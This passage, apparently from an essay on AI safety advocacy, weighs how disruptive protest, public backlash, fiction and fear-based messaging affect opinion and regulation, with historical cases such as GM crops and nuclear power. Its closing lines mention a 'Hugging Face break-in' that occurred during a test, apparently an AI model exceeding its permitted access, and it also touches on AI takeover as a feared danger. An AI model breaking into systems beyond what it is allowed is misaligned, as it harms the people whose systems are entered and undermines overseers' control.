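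Studies of opinion on the issue itself are more encouraging for protesters. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that reading a single news article about such protests had weak but mostly favourable effects on British opinion. An Italian experiment with about 1,000 people found that protests targeting works of art had no meaningful effect on environmental views. Montague's *The impact of protest* reports that attitudes towards animals worsened after one disruptive animal-rights protest, but the effect had gone six months later.

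Disruption therefore seems to hurt the protesters' reputation more than their cause. A group can accept that damage if the public can tell it apart from more moderate groups. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. AI safety groups are less well known, so one group's behaviour could easily affect how people see the rest. When OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to belong to Stop AI, Stop AI and PauseAI quickly condemned violence.

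### Would a backlash be a good thing?

*Reason* warns that a backlash against AI could deny people large benefits. It argues that the anti-nuclear movement destroyed American nuclear power, that opposition to genetic engineering held back useful crops, and that AI tutors and medical tools could be next. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* similarly treats public trust as a way to speed up the adoption of useful AI.

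Nuclear power is the weaker of Reason's examples, because American utilities stopped ordering reactors mostly for economic reasons. GM crops are a better example, because a court revoked the permit for Golden Rice, which was meant to prevent blindness. Even the researcher who studied the GM protests as a model for AI later agreed with a reader that Europe had overregulated the crops. So far, though, there is little sign that Americans are being frightened away from AI, since they keep using more of it.

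Trippenbach and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions decide it, and that the technology lobby is powerful enough to get the rules it wants. A study of nearly 1,800 policy questions by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) supports them. It found that average Americans had almost no independent influence on the outcome. Critics reply that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence.

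Rules can pass without a mass movement. Transformer credits advocates working inside government with Britain's AI Security Institute, parts of the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay parts of its law. Public support may matter most after a law passes. Britain's Online Safety Act has survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, and the government has since tightened it.

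The worry with the most historical support is that fear will produce costly rules that fail to address the danger. Kefauver's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have kept thalidomide off the market, and regulators' new demands after Three Mile Island probably added to the cost of half-built reactors. British teenagers can get round the Online Safety Act's age checks with software that hides their location. A ban on data centres in one county does not make AI models safer.

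These worries only partly conflict, because a rule can be both strict and narrow. Requiring tests of only the few most powerful models would leave most AI tutors and diagnostic tools alone. Europe's GM law was much broader, so a crop with a health benefit faced the same approval system as one designed to survive weedkiller. People who want AI's benefits therefore have a reason to support a narrow rule now, while they can still influence it. The hard disagreement is over what to do if testing shows that a more capable model is too dangerous to release, because that model might be the one that would provide the benefits.

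### Fear, fiction and what is known

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules against larger dangers. Campaigns built on this hope could mislead people. A parent who joins one about companion chatbots might end up supporting a law that does nothing about them. One fair test is whether supporters would object if they knew what the organisers wanted most. Engagious' script passes this test because it moves openly from present harms to future ones and lists every measure people are asked to support.

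Fiction can prepare people for a danger they have never experienced. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, helped draw public attention to it. Trippenbach and colleagues think the film worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, while an AI takeover has no such precedent. Engagious' second script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

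Familiar stories also mislead. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular fiction distracts people from what AI can currently do. An advocate can reasonably use a film to explain an idea, but not as evidence that what it depicts will happen.

Some critics would go further and stop discussing catastrophe in public. A 2023 *Nature* editorial called such talk "fearmongering" and argued for focusing on present risks. *Big bang, low bar* defends discussing the larger risk. Uncertainty is a poor reason for silence when the possible harm is very large, and Hoes and Gilardi found no sign in their experiments that hearing about catastrophic risks makes people care less about present harms.

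Exaggerated warnings can have lasting effects even when they are wrong. Pusztai was wrong about GM potatoes, yet British supermarkets never brought GM ingredients back. The main objection to exaggeration therefore has to be ethical, because it takes away people's chance to judge for themselves. It can also work against anyone who wants narrow rules. People who hear that a technology is risky also tend to think it less useful, so an inflated warning about frontier models could turn them against medical tools that nobody meant to restrict.

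Advocates can describe the Hugging Face break-in without exaggerating, because the facts are alarming enough. They should also say that it happened during a test, that it did not involve a product on sale, and that experts disagree about whether such behaviour could ever lead to a catastrophe.
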